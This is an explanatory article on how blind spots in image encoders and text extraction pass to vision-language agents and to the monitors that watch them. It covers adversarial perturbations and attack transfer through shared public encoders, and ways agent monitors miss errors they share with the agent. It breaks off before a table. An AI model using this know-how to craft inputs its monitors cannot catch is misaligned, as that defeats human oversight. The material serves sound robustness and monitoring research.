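# How a perception component's blind spots pass to the whole AI system

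## How a system built from components takes in the world

Many AI systems that work with pictures, web pages or sensor readings are chains of programs. The first program, the perception component, turns raw input such as pixels or characters into a representation, usually long lists of numbers. The later programs, called downstream models, work only from that representation. A downstream model may be a language model that answers questions, a planner that steers a car, or a monitor that watches an AI agent and flags problems. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as clicking through a website, as well as giving answers.

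If the first component misses a difference in the input or registers it wrongly, when does the whole system lose that difference? When a monitor contains the same kinds of parts as the agent it watches, how much of what the agent misses will the monitor miss too?

### One image and one sentence

Suppose a shopping agent receives a 512-by-512-pixel picture of a product page, along with the sentence "Returns accepted within 30 days" from that page. The picture and the sentence take separate paths and are combined only in the language model.

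The system shrinks large pictures before any neural network processes them. On the standard tier of Claude models, a 1920×1080 screenshot is reduced to 1456×819, losing about two-fifths of its pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. Models from Claude 4.7 onward take the same screenshot at full size. For GPT-6 Astra, the developer chooses the detail setting. According to OpenAI, "high" shrinks a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600, and "low" makes every image fit within 512×512. Small print can become illegible at this stage, before the system has interpreted anything. The picture in the example is small enough to pass unchanged.

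Next, software cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 512×512 image gives 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, two families of vision-language models (models that answer in text about images) with publicly downloadable weights. Patch sizes vary by product. Claude's patches are 28×28 pixels and OpenAI's are 32×32.

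An image encoder, a neural network with a few hundred million parameters in most of these systems, then turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that also includes information from the surrounding patches. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the list has 1,152 entries. A 16×16 colour patch holds only 768 values (256 pixels, three colours each), so if an encoder loses detail at this point, the cause is unlikely to be a lack of room and more likely to be what it learned to keep during training.

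After the encoder, a connector converts the embeddings into a form the language model can take in, usually reducing their number to save computation. Qwen3-VL's connector turns each block of 2×2 patch embeddings into one visual token, so the 1,024 embeddings become 256 tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a side route that carries embeddings from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. This gives the language model more information, but all of it still comes from the encoder.

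Reducing the number of image tokens doesn't always lose information. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) cut 729 tokens per image tile to 243 but make each one three times as wide, from 1,152 numbers to 3,456, so that step rearranges the numbers without discarding any. Google's Gemma 3 averages embeddings instead. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how it divides an 896×896 image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 tokens, so sixteen embeddings become one. Many different sets of sixteen have the same average, so no later layer can recover the original set from the average.

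The language model receives the resulting visual tokens as if they were words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the chain as a formula. If x is the image, E the encoder, P the connector and q the user's question, the language model computes the probability of an answer from the sequence [P(E(x)); q]. The image x appears only as the input to E. Their language model has 743 billion parameters, while the perception stack, their term for everything that processes the image before the language model, has fewer than half a billion.

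The sentence about returns goes through fewer steps when a web-browsing agent receives the page as text, which some program must first extract. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide to the software through which Claude operates a browser, describes two ways to do this. One returns the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's buttons, links and text that browsers also supply to screen readers. The other returns the visible text, giving priority to the main article. Both may leave out parts of the page. Content drawn on a canvas often has no useful entry in the tree, and Anthropic tells developers to cap the tree's text at 50,000 characters. A tokenizer then splits the extracted text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. The language model looks up an embedding for each number and works from the embeddings, without receiving the letters. Tokenization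 also has blind spots, which the tests of the text path cover.

The language model produces an action from the joined sequence of visual and text tokens. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the counterpart for a whole desktop, this is a short instruction such as a left click at given pixel coordinates. The developer's application carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The agent can therefore look more than once. Claude can request a zoomed image of one region at full resolution, and in a browser it can compare the screenshot with the page's text. A detail lost in one pass may be recovered in another if something prompts the agent to look.

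### Why so many encoders are relatives of CLIP

Most of the encoders named so far derive their method or weights from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption. That proved slow, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which caption belongs to which image.

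Each training batch contains N images and their N captions. An image encoder turns each image into an embedding, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and the program computes a similarity score s(i,j) for each of the N×N combinations of image i and caption j. The N true pairs should score high and the others low. The penalty for image i is −log[exp s(i,i) / Σⱼ exp s(i,j)], which falls towards zero as the true caption's score rises above the others. An equivalent penalty for each caption compares its scores across all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each batch had slightly more than a billion combinations, of which 32,768 were correct.

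CLIP's training objective rewards whatever helps to pick the right caption from a large set of mostly unrelated ones. The encoder has to place a photograph of a dog on a beach near "my dog at the beach" and far from thousands of captions about cars and cakes. Which way the dog faces seldom decides the match, and people rarely write it down, so the training does little to make the encoder preserve it. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP still learned more than coarse categories, including how to read text in images and recognise actions in videos, presumably because captions on the web often mention such things.

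Developers reuse these encoders because the embeddings already reflect distinctions that people make in language, so a small connector is enough to attach them to a language model. Lee and colleagues joined the encoder from one model, Kimi K2.6, to another, GLM-5.2, which had no vision of its own. They trained only a connector of 50 million parameters, which cost far less than training a new encoder would have. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, the combined model answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the images and 42.3% without them.

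As a result, many vision encoders derive from a few earlier ones. Qwen3-VL's developers started from SigLIP 2, Google's successor to SigLIP, an earlier variant of CLIP, and trained it further. SigLIP 2 is also used in the small models described in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and in the models of *20/20 Vision Language Models*. Gemma 3 and the related T5Gemma 2 share a SigLIP encoder with about 417 million parameters. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the developers of the older Qwen2.5-VL first trained its encoder with a CLIP-style objective. Even separately trained encoders can be related through their data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP, learned from two billion image-text pairs that had been filtered using OpenAI's CLIP.

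It is harder to say how far the leading closed models belong to this family, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides give patch sizes and resizing rules but do not describe the network that processes the patches.

### Blind spots: merged inputs and misread inputs

A blind spot is a difference in the input that a component's output omits or misrepresents. These two failures affect later components differently.

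Two different inputs are merged when a component gives them the same, or nearly the same, representation. Anthropic notes that Claude uses only the first frame of an animation. Two animated greeting cards that open on the same bunch of flowers are therefore identical to it, even if one goes on to read "Happy birthday" and the other "Get well soon". Similarly, CLIP's text encoder converts all text to lower case, so it cannot distinguish "Polish" from "polish". *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that when the two representations are exactly equal, no later part of the system can separate the inputs again. When they are only nearly equal, a later part might still pick up the difference. Merging causes problems when the task depends on that difference, but most merging is harmless and much of it is intended, as when an encoder places two photographs of the same cat close together.

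A component misreads an input when it represents it as something else, as when a scanner takes a faint 8 on a receipt for a 3. The later parts receive a clear but false report, though they may still catch the mistake from context, for example if the items on the receipt no longer add up to the total. People can also cause misreadings on purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites a pair of printed eyeglass frames that led face recognition systems to identify the wearer as another person. Misreading can overlap with merging, since a system that takes one person's face for another's in effect treats the two as the same.

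### What an attacker knows, and how researchers measure success

Ordinary use reveals some blind spots by accident, but an attacker searches for them, and the success of the search depends on what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between, and those who have only the encoder are especially important for systems built from components. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The attacker needs neither the language model nor the user's question, and one altered image can work against both captioning and question answering because both tasks use the same embeddings. When a product contains a public encoder,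 an attacker can get this level of access by downloading it.

Attacks on images often work through changes too small for a person to notice. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value in a pixel, written as a fraction of the colour scale, which runs from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets a colour value of 120 move to anything between 116 and 124. Mei and colleagues used 2/255 and 4/255. Although each change is small, a 512×512 image contains 786,432 colour values, and the attacker may adjust all of them at once. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which direction to move each value so that hundreds of thousands of tiny shifts push the embedding the same way. Visible attacks, such as printed stickers, may change colours by any amount, but only within one area of the image.

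An attacker who cannot see a system's weights can compute the altered image on a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the target, and then try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. NIST reports that several research groups attribute transfer to separately trained models learning similar boundaries between categories. Encoder reuse is another, simpler reason, since the surrogate may contain the same encoder as the target. A successful transfer between two products that share an encoder is therefore weak evidence that attacks will transfer between products with different encoders.

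The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the target gives the output that the study counts as success. That criterion can vary by task. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which tests attacks on several vision-language tasks, counts an attack on image search as successful when a previously correct match drops out of the top results, and an attack on object location as successful when the region the model marks overlaps its original answer by less than half. The denominator also varies. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, computes its rate over a subset of "attackable" cases. If an attack succeeds in 30 of 100 episodes and only 60 of them were attackable, the rate is 30% of all episodes but 50% of attackable ones.

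An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on the evaluator as on the attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical chatbot responses to eight automatic evaluators that earlier studies had used. For one model's 520 responses to an attack, the evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%; a human annotator arrived at 5.0%. Two of the evaluators disagreed on which of two models was more vulnerable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of such rates are unsupported for this sort of reason. A rate from one study can show that an attack works, and comparisons within a study are usually sound if the criterion stays fixed, but ranking systems by rates from different studies is much riskier.

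### Where a monitor sits

A monitor can check an agent's inputs before the agent acts on them. Anthropic runs classifiers of this kind with its browser and computer tools. They scan the page text or screenshots returned by a tool for instructions planted by outsiders, and when they find something suspicious, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. A monitor can also check the agent's outputs, either the actions it proposes or the reasoning it has written down.

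The monitor's input matters more than its position in the system. If it receives the screenshot, it processes the pixels with its own encoder. If it receives the page's extracted text, it misses everything the extraction program left out, just as the agent does. If it receives only the agent's written record, it depends entirely on the agent's perception. Suppose the shopping agent misreads a price of $1,500 as $150, notes that this is within the user's budget of $200, and clicks "buy". The record is consistent, so a monitor that receives only the record has no basis for flagging the purchase.

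A monitor with its own copy of the screenshot could detect the missing zero, but that depends on its encoder. As Mahran observes, a monitor's verdict is also computed from what the monitor perceives. If the monitor uses the agent's encoder, or a similar one with the same weakness, both may fail on the same image. A failure that the agent and monitor share because they depend on the same or similar components is called a common-cause miss.

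## What can be proved about a system that sees through one component

A one-line proof shows that when a perception component gives two inputs exactly the same representation, no later part of the system can distinguish them. The proof's assumptions are harder to deal with, as is the more common case where the two representations are close but not equal.

### Classes of inputs that an agent cannot tell apart

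Mahran describes an agent as two maps. The perception map P takes an input s to a percept P(s), which is everything the agent registers about that input. The emission map E takes the percept to an action, so the agent's behaviour is E(P(s)). For the shopping agent, P could be the resizing software and the image encoder, and E everything after them.

Two inputs belong to the same class when P gives them the same percept. Every possible input belongs to exactly one class, so the classes form a partition. One agent's partition refines another's if each class in the first fits inside a single class in the second. The first then separates every pair of inputs that the second separates, and perhaps more.

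Often neither of two partitions refines the other. Mahran's example has twenty inputs, each a solution to a maths problem with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who checks only the final answer sorts them into ten classes of two. A second reader checks both the reasoning and the final answer but reads every 8 as a 3, so it sorts the inputs into eighteen classes. The second reader distinguishes valid from flawed reasoning, which the judge cannot do, but it confuses two answers that the judge can tell apart.

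Mahran's lemma is that anything an agent computes from its percepts is constant within a class. Let f be such a quantity, so f(s) = g(P(s)) for some function g. If s and s′ are in the same class, then P(s) = P(s′), so f(s) = g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) = f(s′).

The proof places no limit on g, which can be a language model of any size that reasons for any length of time. The quantity f can be an answer, a confidence score or a monitor's flag, so an agent that receives the two inputs on separate occasions cannot report that it is missing a difference between them. If the two inputs have no correct answer in common, the agent gets at least one wrong.

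Random answers help only a little. If the agent draws its answer independently each time, its chance of getting both inputs right is at most λ(1−λ), where λ is the chance that its answer is correct for the first input. That product never exceeds a quarter, so the chance of answering correctly every time over ten trials of each input is below one in a million.

The lemma works in one direction only. An agent that separates two inputs may still answer both wrongly, because it also has to use the difference.

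### An encoder that averages pixels

Suppose an encoder replaces each 2×2 block of pixels in a greyscale picture with the block's average brightness. In a checkerboard whose single pixels alternate between brightness 100 and 200, every block averages (100 + 200 + 200 + 100)/4 = 150. The encoder's output is therefore the same as for a flat grey picture of brightness 150.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two pictures and asks the system whether the picture has a pattern. Because both pictures have the same representation, no rule for answering can be right more than half the time on average. Yet every pixel differs by 50 between them, more than ten times the change that a perturbation budget of 4/255 allows. The size of a change in the pixels is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in the representation.

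Such an encoder gives many different blocks the same output. Four pixels with 256 brightness levels each can form about 4.3 billion different blocks, but there are only 1,021 possible averages, or about one for every 4.2 million blocks. This matters little for sorting holiday photographs, but a system that inspects fabric may be unable to detect the fine weave it was built to find.

### When the encoder loses a fact only some of the time

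The lemma deals with one pair of inputs at a time. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, is the corresponding result for a component that keeps a fact in some cases and loses it in others. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

Let X be a fact about the scene, Y the encoder's output and Z the system's answer. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so the answer cannot contain more information about the fact than the encoder's output does. Tulsiani (2025) gives a short proof in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of university lecture notes. Let H(X|Y) be the uncertainty about X once Y is known. If Z is computed from Y, then knowing both is the same as knowing Y alone, so H(X|Y) = H(X|Y,Z). Forgetting Y cannot reduce the uncertainty about X, so H(X|Y,Z) ≤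 H(X|Z). Subtracting each side from H(X) gives the inequality. It also holds when Z is partly random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to X once Y is known. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) cover the field in their textbook, *Information Theory*.

Some processing loses no information. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that a one-to-one function leaves mutual information unchanged. A function can also discard most of its input and keep everything relevant. For example, the number of heads in a series of tosses contains as much information about a coin's bias as the full sequence does. An ideal perception component would likewise discard only what is irrelevant to its task.

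Suppose a car's planner must determine whether a pedestrian is ahead, and yes and no are equally likely. The encoder loses the answer in 40% of scenes, whatever the answer is. The planner can be right in the other 60%, but it has to guess in the 40% and will be right in half of those on average, so its best average accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80%. The answer carries 1 bit of information, of which the representation retains 0.6 bits on average.

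The number of bits an encoder preserves only loosely constrains the error rate. Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, implies here that the error rate must be at least about 8%, while the direct calculation gives 20%. A bit count is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim unless it comes with the error rate for the task.

Average accuracy also depends on who chooses the scenes. An attacker who presents only scenes from the lost 40% lowers accuracy to 50% without changing the encoder. If the attacker also chooses the correct answer and knows how the planner guesses, a planner that always guesses the same way is wrong every time. The planner can get back to 50% only by guessing at random.

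Ordinary conditions can hide the same weakness. If nine in ten of the lost scenes contain no pedestrian, a planner that outputs "no" for all of them scores 96% overall, even though it misses every pedestrian in those scenes.

### Inputs that are nearly merged

In Mahran's model, two inputs are either in the same class or not. Mahran leaves open how far the results extend to inputs that an agent can barely distinguish.

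Suppose the later part has bounded sensitivity, meaning that its output h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the representation. Then for two representations z and z′, |h(z) − h(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖, where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between them. With L = 10 and a distance of 0.01, a monitor's suspicion scores for the two inputs can differ by at most 0.1. That may be enough to tell them apart if the scores fall on opposite sides of the alarm threshold and the computation is precise. If rounding or random noise shifts scores by as much as 0.1, the monitor will often confuse the two inputs.

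CLIP's matching score has such a bound, with L = 1, because it is the inner product of two vectors of length one. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) applies this to captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". A text encoder that represented which words occur, but not their order, would give both captions the same vector, so the right caption could not score higher than the wrong one for any image.

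For near-merging, Lo compares both captions with a reference vector computed from the words alone. If each caption's similarity to the reference is at least 1 − δ, then each lies within √(2δ) of the reference, and the captions are at most 2√(2δ) apart. The correct caption can then outscore the wrong one by at most 2√(2δ), which is 0.4 when δ = 0.02.

Lo measured the text encoders of 18 CLIP-like models and found that the actual distances were only about 25–35% of this ceiling, so the models could have separated the captions further. Lo attributes much of the gap to training, which offers almost no reward for separating them. Ignoring which colour goes with which object raises a scorer's training loss by at most (π + π′) log 2, apart from a term that becomes tiny when unrelated captions are easy to reject. π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π′ is the share that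 happen to contain the same words. If the two add up to one in a thousand, this bound is about 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for pure guessing.

These small distances seem to matter in practice. On SugarCrepe, a test that pairs correct captions with slightly altered ones, Lo compared the distances with the accuracy of 14 models. The models most often got wrong the kinds of alteration that moved the embedding least, with a correlation of 0.99. That correlation is between averages for whole categories of alteration, so it is weaker evidence about any single caption.

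No theorem shows that CLIP-style models must confuse which object has which colour. The existing theorems show only what follows if the models' embeddings or training have certain properties. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out geometric conditions that perfect image and caption embeddings would have to meet, and reports that CLIP does not meet them. However, Lo proves that some set of embeddings satisfies a somewhat different version of these conditions, even with few dimensions.

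Language models are harder to bound because a deep network can amplify a tiny difference in its input. Without a useful value of L, the inequality allows almost any difference in the output.

### What a connector preserves

For one kind of connector, by contrast, a proof guarantees that differences in the encoder's output survive. Mei and colleagues consider a connector that multiplies each patch embedding by a fixed matrix W. If the encoder's output changes by Δ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all its numbers, the connector's output changes by at least σ_min·Δ. Here σ_min is the smallest singular value of W, which is the smallest factor by which W can scale a change.

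The proof uses the fact that the connector is linear. If the encoder's output moves from z to z̃, the connector's output moves by z̃W − zW = (z̃ − z)W. W multiplies the size of any such change by at least σ_min, its smallest singular value. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, Mei and colleagues report a σ_min of about 0.597. A change of size 10 in the encoder's output would then change the language model's input by at least about 5.97.

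The guarantee requires σ_min to be above zero. It can be in LLaVA, because W turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 and so need not map any direction to zero. Gemma 3 fails this condition because it averages sixteen embeddings into one. The connector must also be linear. LLaVA-1.5 uses two linear layers with a non-linear function between them, so the proposition fits the original LLaVA better than LLaVA-1.5, which is where the 0.597 comes from.

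Even where the proposition applies, it takes Δ as given. The attack experiments address how large a change an attacker can cause and what the language model then does with it.

It does, however, weaken a broader claim about connectors. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that projecting visual features into a language model's space destroys geometric detail that no amount of reasoning in text can recover. Their bound is error ≤ L(ε_enc + ε_proj), where ε_enc and ε_proj measure what the encoder and the connector lose. This is only an upper bound, so large losses allow a large error but don't guarantee one.

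Gao and colleagues derive a minimum error by assuming that the connector brings images with the same meaning but different geometry much closer together. Their conclusion follows from the lemma if the connector makes these images identical, but if it only makes them close, a later component could in principle still separate them. A linear connector with σ_min above zero loses nothing in exact arithmetic, because one can calculate the encoder's output from the connector's. Such a system may still lose detail elsewhere.

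### Second routes and second looks

All these limits assume that the input reaches the answer only through the representation in question. Deployed agents often break that assumption.

Zooming undoes the merge in the averaging example. Suppose a tool crops part of the original checkerboard and enlarges it by repeating each pixel in a 2×2 block. The encoder then averages four identical pixels and returns their exact value, so the pattern reappears. Enlarging the encoder's output would not restore the pattern, because the averaging has already removed it.

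This fits Mahran's model in two ways. If the agent is the AI model alone, the enlarged crop is a new input, which may belong to a different class. If the agent is the whole system, including its tools, its partition of inputs was finer from the start.

The lemma still applies to the decision to zoom. The agent makes that decision from its first percept, which is the same for both pictures, so an agent that zooms only when something looks odd will zoom on both or on neither. A fixed rule, such as always enlarging the price before buying, avoids this problem. So does a cue from outside the image, such as a mismatch with the page's text.

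Gao and colleagues are sceptical of tools because the language model still receives only their outputs and reasons in text. This objection seems too strong for detail lost through low resolution, as the checkerboard example shows. It is stronger when the encoder doesn't capture a property at any magnification. For example, if an encoder doesn't capture which way an arrow points, enlarging the arrow won't help.

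A second route works much like a second look. When an agent receives both a screenshot and the page's text, two pages remain merged only if they match on both routes. The same rule determines whether an extra monitor adds anything. The user's question can also be a route. Someone who asks "Why does this cost $1,500?" has supplied the digit that the encoder dropped. For a car, later frames can supply missing information, since a pedestrian missed in one frame may be visible in the next. Mahran's basic model leaves out memory between inputs, so applying it to a moving car would require treating the whole sequence of frames as a single input.

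The data-processing inequality is easy to misapply when a system has a second route to its input. *MIRL* (2026), which trains vision-language models to reason about images, considers a model that first writes a description of the image and then reasons from it. It suggests, by analogy with the inequality, that the answer can contain no more information about the image than the description does. This strictly follows only if the model answers from the description alone, but the model normally still has access to the visual tokens. The inequality does hold exactly for a monitor that receives only the description.

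### Do real encoders merge anything that matters?

Counting is enough to prove that some encoders give different images the same output. A 512×512 colour image takes up 786,432 bytes. If an encoder reduces it to one vector of 512 numbers, a size that CLIP uses, and stores each number in two bytes, the vector takes up 1,024 bytes. There are vastly more possible images than possible vectors, so many images must share a vector. But almost all possible images are meaningless noise, so the count doesn't show whether any two useful photographs share one. The argument also doesn't apply to Qwen3-VL, because its patch embeddings together hold more numbers than the image has colour values.

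For text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model that reads tokens from left to right almost never gives two different prompts exactly the same internal state. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights separates the prompts, so the distance can be zero only on a set with no volume. Random initial weights fall in that set with probability zero, and ordinary training does not move them into it.

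Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none with the same final state. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, though coarse rounding can also create them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no prompts that shared a state when the models' internal values were stored at full precision or in 8 bits, but a modest number when they were stored in 4 bits.

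Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether a similar theorem holds for vision transformers, which most of these image encoders use. If it does, exact merging in such systems would come mainly from resizing, averaging and rounding, and the lemma would seldom apply to the network itself. The main concern would then be near-merging, for which the proofs are weakest.

Researchers can search for merged images directly. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) applies the term to different images that produce the same activation in a chosen layer of a network. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) started with noisy grey images and adjusted them until their embeddings approached that of a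 real photograph. The results were meaningless to a human viewer when the search used ordinary CLIP, but they resembled the photograph, including its small text, when it used a version trained to resist attacks. Repeated searches with that version produced images that differed mostly by slight shifts or a left-right flip.

Meaningless patterns that the encoder cannot distinguish from a photograph rarely occur by accident, but an attacker can make them. A left-right flip is harmless in a picture of a dog but serious in a picture of a road sign. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trained networks to rebuild images from encoder outputs and found small, local distortions. These would also hardly matter in a landscape, but on a price tag they could affect a decimal point.

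Dense text is a clearer example of loss that matters. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) increased the amount of text in images and found that recognition was stable at first, then became erratic, and finally collapsed. It attributes the erratic stage to how letters fall across patch boundaries, which is reversible, and the collapse to visual tokens running out of capacity.

Other errors that look like encoder blind spots have a different cause. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three models that often failed to list the coordinates of points in a chart correctly, but a probe, a small model trained on the encoder's output, recovered the positions with 100% accuracy. The encoders had not given different charts the same output, so the lemma does not explain these errors, and a better encoder might not have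 prevented them.

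## Measurements inside models: is the information lost in the encoder or after it?

When a vision-language model misjudges a picture, the encoder may have dropped the relevant detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers compare what the encoder preserves with the full model's answers. In 2024 the evidence seemed to point to the encoder. Most later measurements have pointed to the parts after the encoder, though not for every kind of detail.

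### Pairs of images that CLIP barely distinguishes

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for images that look different to a person but get nearly the same embedding from CLIP. To find them automatically, they compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that was trained on images without captions and tends to preserve more visual detail. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They ran both encoders on two large image collections and looked for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which they called CLIP-blind pairs. In one pair, a dog's head rests on carpet in one image and on bare floor in the other.

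They built a test called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) from 150 such pairs, with 300 questions in total. For each pair, a person identified the difference between the images and wrote a simple two-choice question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The model answers the question for each image separately and gets credit only if both answers are correct. Guessing therefore earns 25%, and a model that gives the same answer for both images earns nothing.

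Google's Gemini scored 40.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4V 38.7%. LLaVA-1.5, which contains CLIP, scored 24.7%, and five other models scored between 6% and 19%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, but that score counts single questions, while the models' scores count pairs. People got about 13 questions wrong, which affects at most 13 pairs, so their score would still be at least 91% if it counted pairs.

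A system that received the same representation for both images of every pair could not average more than 25%. Gemini and GPT-4V scored higher, so they told the two images apart in at least some of the pairs.

Tong and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relations
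- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

In a test of these patterns without a language model, ten CLIP-type encoders matched captions to images, with 15 pairs for each pattern. Larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns: colour and appearance, and state and condition. On orientation, the best encoder got 27% of the pairs right, about what guessing would give, and one with five billion parameters got 13%. One pair changes a score by almost seven percentage points, so small differences between encoders mean little.

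LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-type encoders, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Tong and colleagues took this as a sign that the encoder's weaknesses pass to the full model.

That is plausible, but a correlation over nine patterns can have other causes. Captions that rarely mention direction may also have given the language model few examples linking "left" and "right" to pictures. The search for CLIP-blind pairs compared one summary embedding per image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives an embedding for every patch. Two images can have nearly the same summary embedding even when some of their patches differ clearly.

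*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) gives some evidence that the patches contain more than the summary suggests. It changed how LLaVA-1.5 chooses words, comparing each word's probability with and without the image and favouring words that the image makes more likely. This worked about as well as adding DINOv2 as a second encoder. The encoder had not changed, so it must already have preserved the information behind any answers that improved.

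### Newer models on similar tests

CLIP itself still does poorly on these patterns after modest retraining. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, gave a CLIP encoder a short round of extra training, guided partly by DINOv2. The retrained encoder scored 24.2% on MMVP, versus 19.0% for an earlier retraining method. Heavier methods that use image generators during training have brought larger gains.

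Wang and colleagues also put their retrained encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without adjusting the connector or the language model. Across eight tests, the full model showed no net change. This could mean the encoder was not the main bottleneck, or that the later parts would need retraining to benefit from it.

Full models have improved more. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how strongly a model's answers depend on the relevant part of the picture. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL got 15% wrong on the fifth of MMVP questions where its answers depended least on that part, and 25% wrong on the fifth where they depended most. These rates count single questions, while the 2024 scores count pairs, so they are not directly comparable. But a model that got 25% of all 300 questions wrong would still get at least half of the pairs right, more than Gemini did in 2024.

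Strong models still get some simple questions wrong. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students on an AI course proposed questions that seemed easy for people but leading chatbots got wrong in October 2025. On the questions that included a picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. No model scored above 60% on counting objects in images.

These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the students chose questions that chatbots had already failed, and only about 43 of the 235 questions combined a picture with a written answer. The two models scored 83% and 84% on text-only questions, so the gap between them on pictures probably comes from perception or from how they use what they perceive. Distinguishing between these causes requires measurements inside the model.

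### How a probe works

A probe tests whether a particular fact can be read from a model's internal numbers. Suppose researchers want to know whether an encoder's embeddings contain the direction an arrow points. They run a few thousand pictures of arrows through the encoder, record the embeddings and label each one "left" or "right". They leave the encoder unchanged and train a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the embedding. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes w·z + b, where z is the embedding and w and b are learned numbers. It predicts "right" if the result is positive. The researchers then test the probe on pictures that were not in its training data.

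If the probe does much better than chance on the new pictures, the embeddings must contain information about the direction, because the data-processing inequality implies that a probe cannot recover information the encoder discarded. This is good evidence that the encoder did not merge the inputs.

The probe's success is much weaker evidence that the full model can use the information. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of exactly this task, while the language model may have seen hardly any. Suppose left and right arrows differ only along one direction in the embedding space, and the language model's weights multiply any difference in that direction by zero. The probe can then classify every arrow correctly even though the language model can't tell left from right. Even if the difference survives into later layers, the model's answer may not depend on it.

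A flexible probe's accuracy can also come largely from what the probe itself learns. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore recommends comparing that accuracy with accuracy on a control task, in which researchers assign labels arbitrarily and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does almost as well on the arbitrary labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the encoder.

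A probe can fail even when the information is present, because the information may be in a form that the probe cannot read. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes this limitation of its own probes of 14 encoders. The probes' input was the average of each picture's patch embeddings, and averaging can remove differences that the separate patches still contain.

A later layer can't contain more information about the picture than the layers that feed it, but it can make that information easier or harder for a probe to read. Probe accuracy can therefore rise from one layer to the next, and a fall doesn't necessarily mean that information has been lost.

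### Encoders that outperform the models built on them

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared four encoders with full models that contained the same encoders. In one task, the model receives two photographs of the same scene, taken from different viewpoints or in different light. A dot marks a point in the first, and the model must choose the matching point from four marked in the second. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues chose the point whose patch embedding was most similar to that of the original dot, which required no training. Of the six tasks, only judging depth needed a trained readout.

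The encoders did better than the full models on every task. The table below gives the accuracies for CLIP on four of the tasks. The last two columns give the full model's accuracy with a blank image and the accuracy of random guessing.

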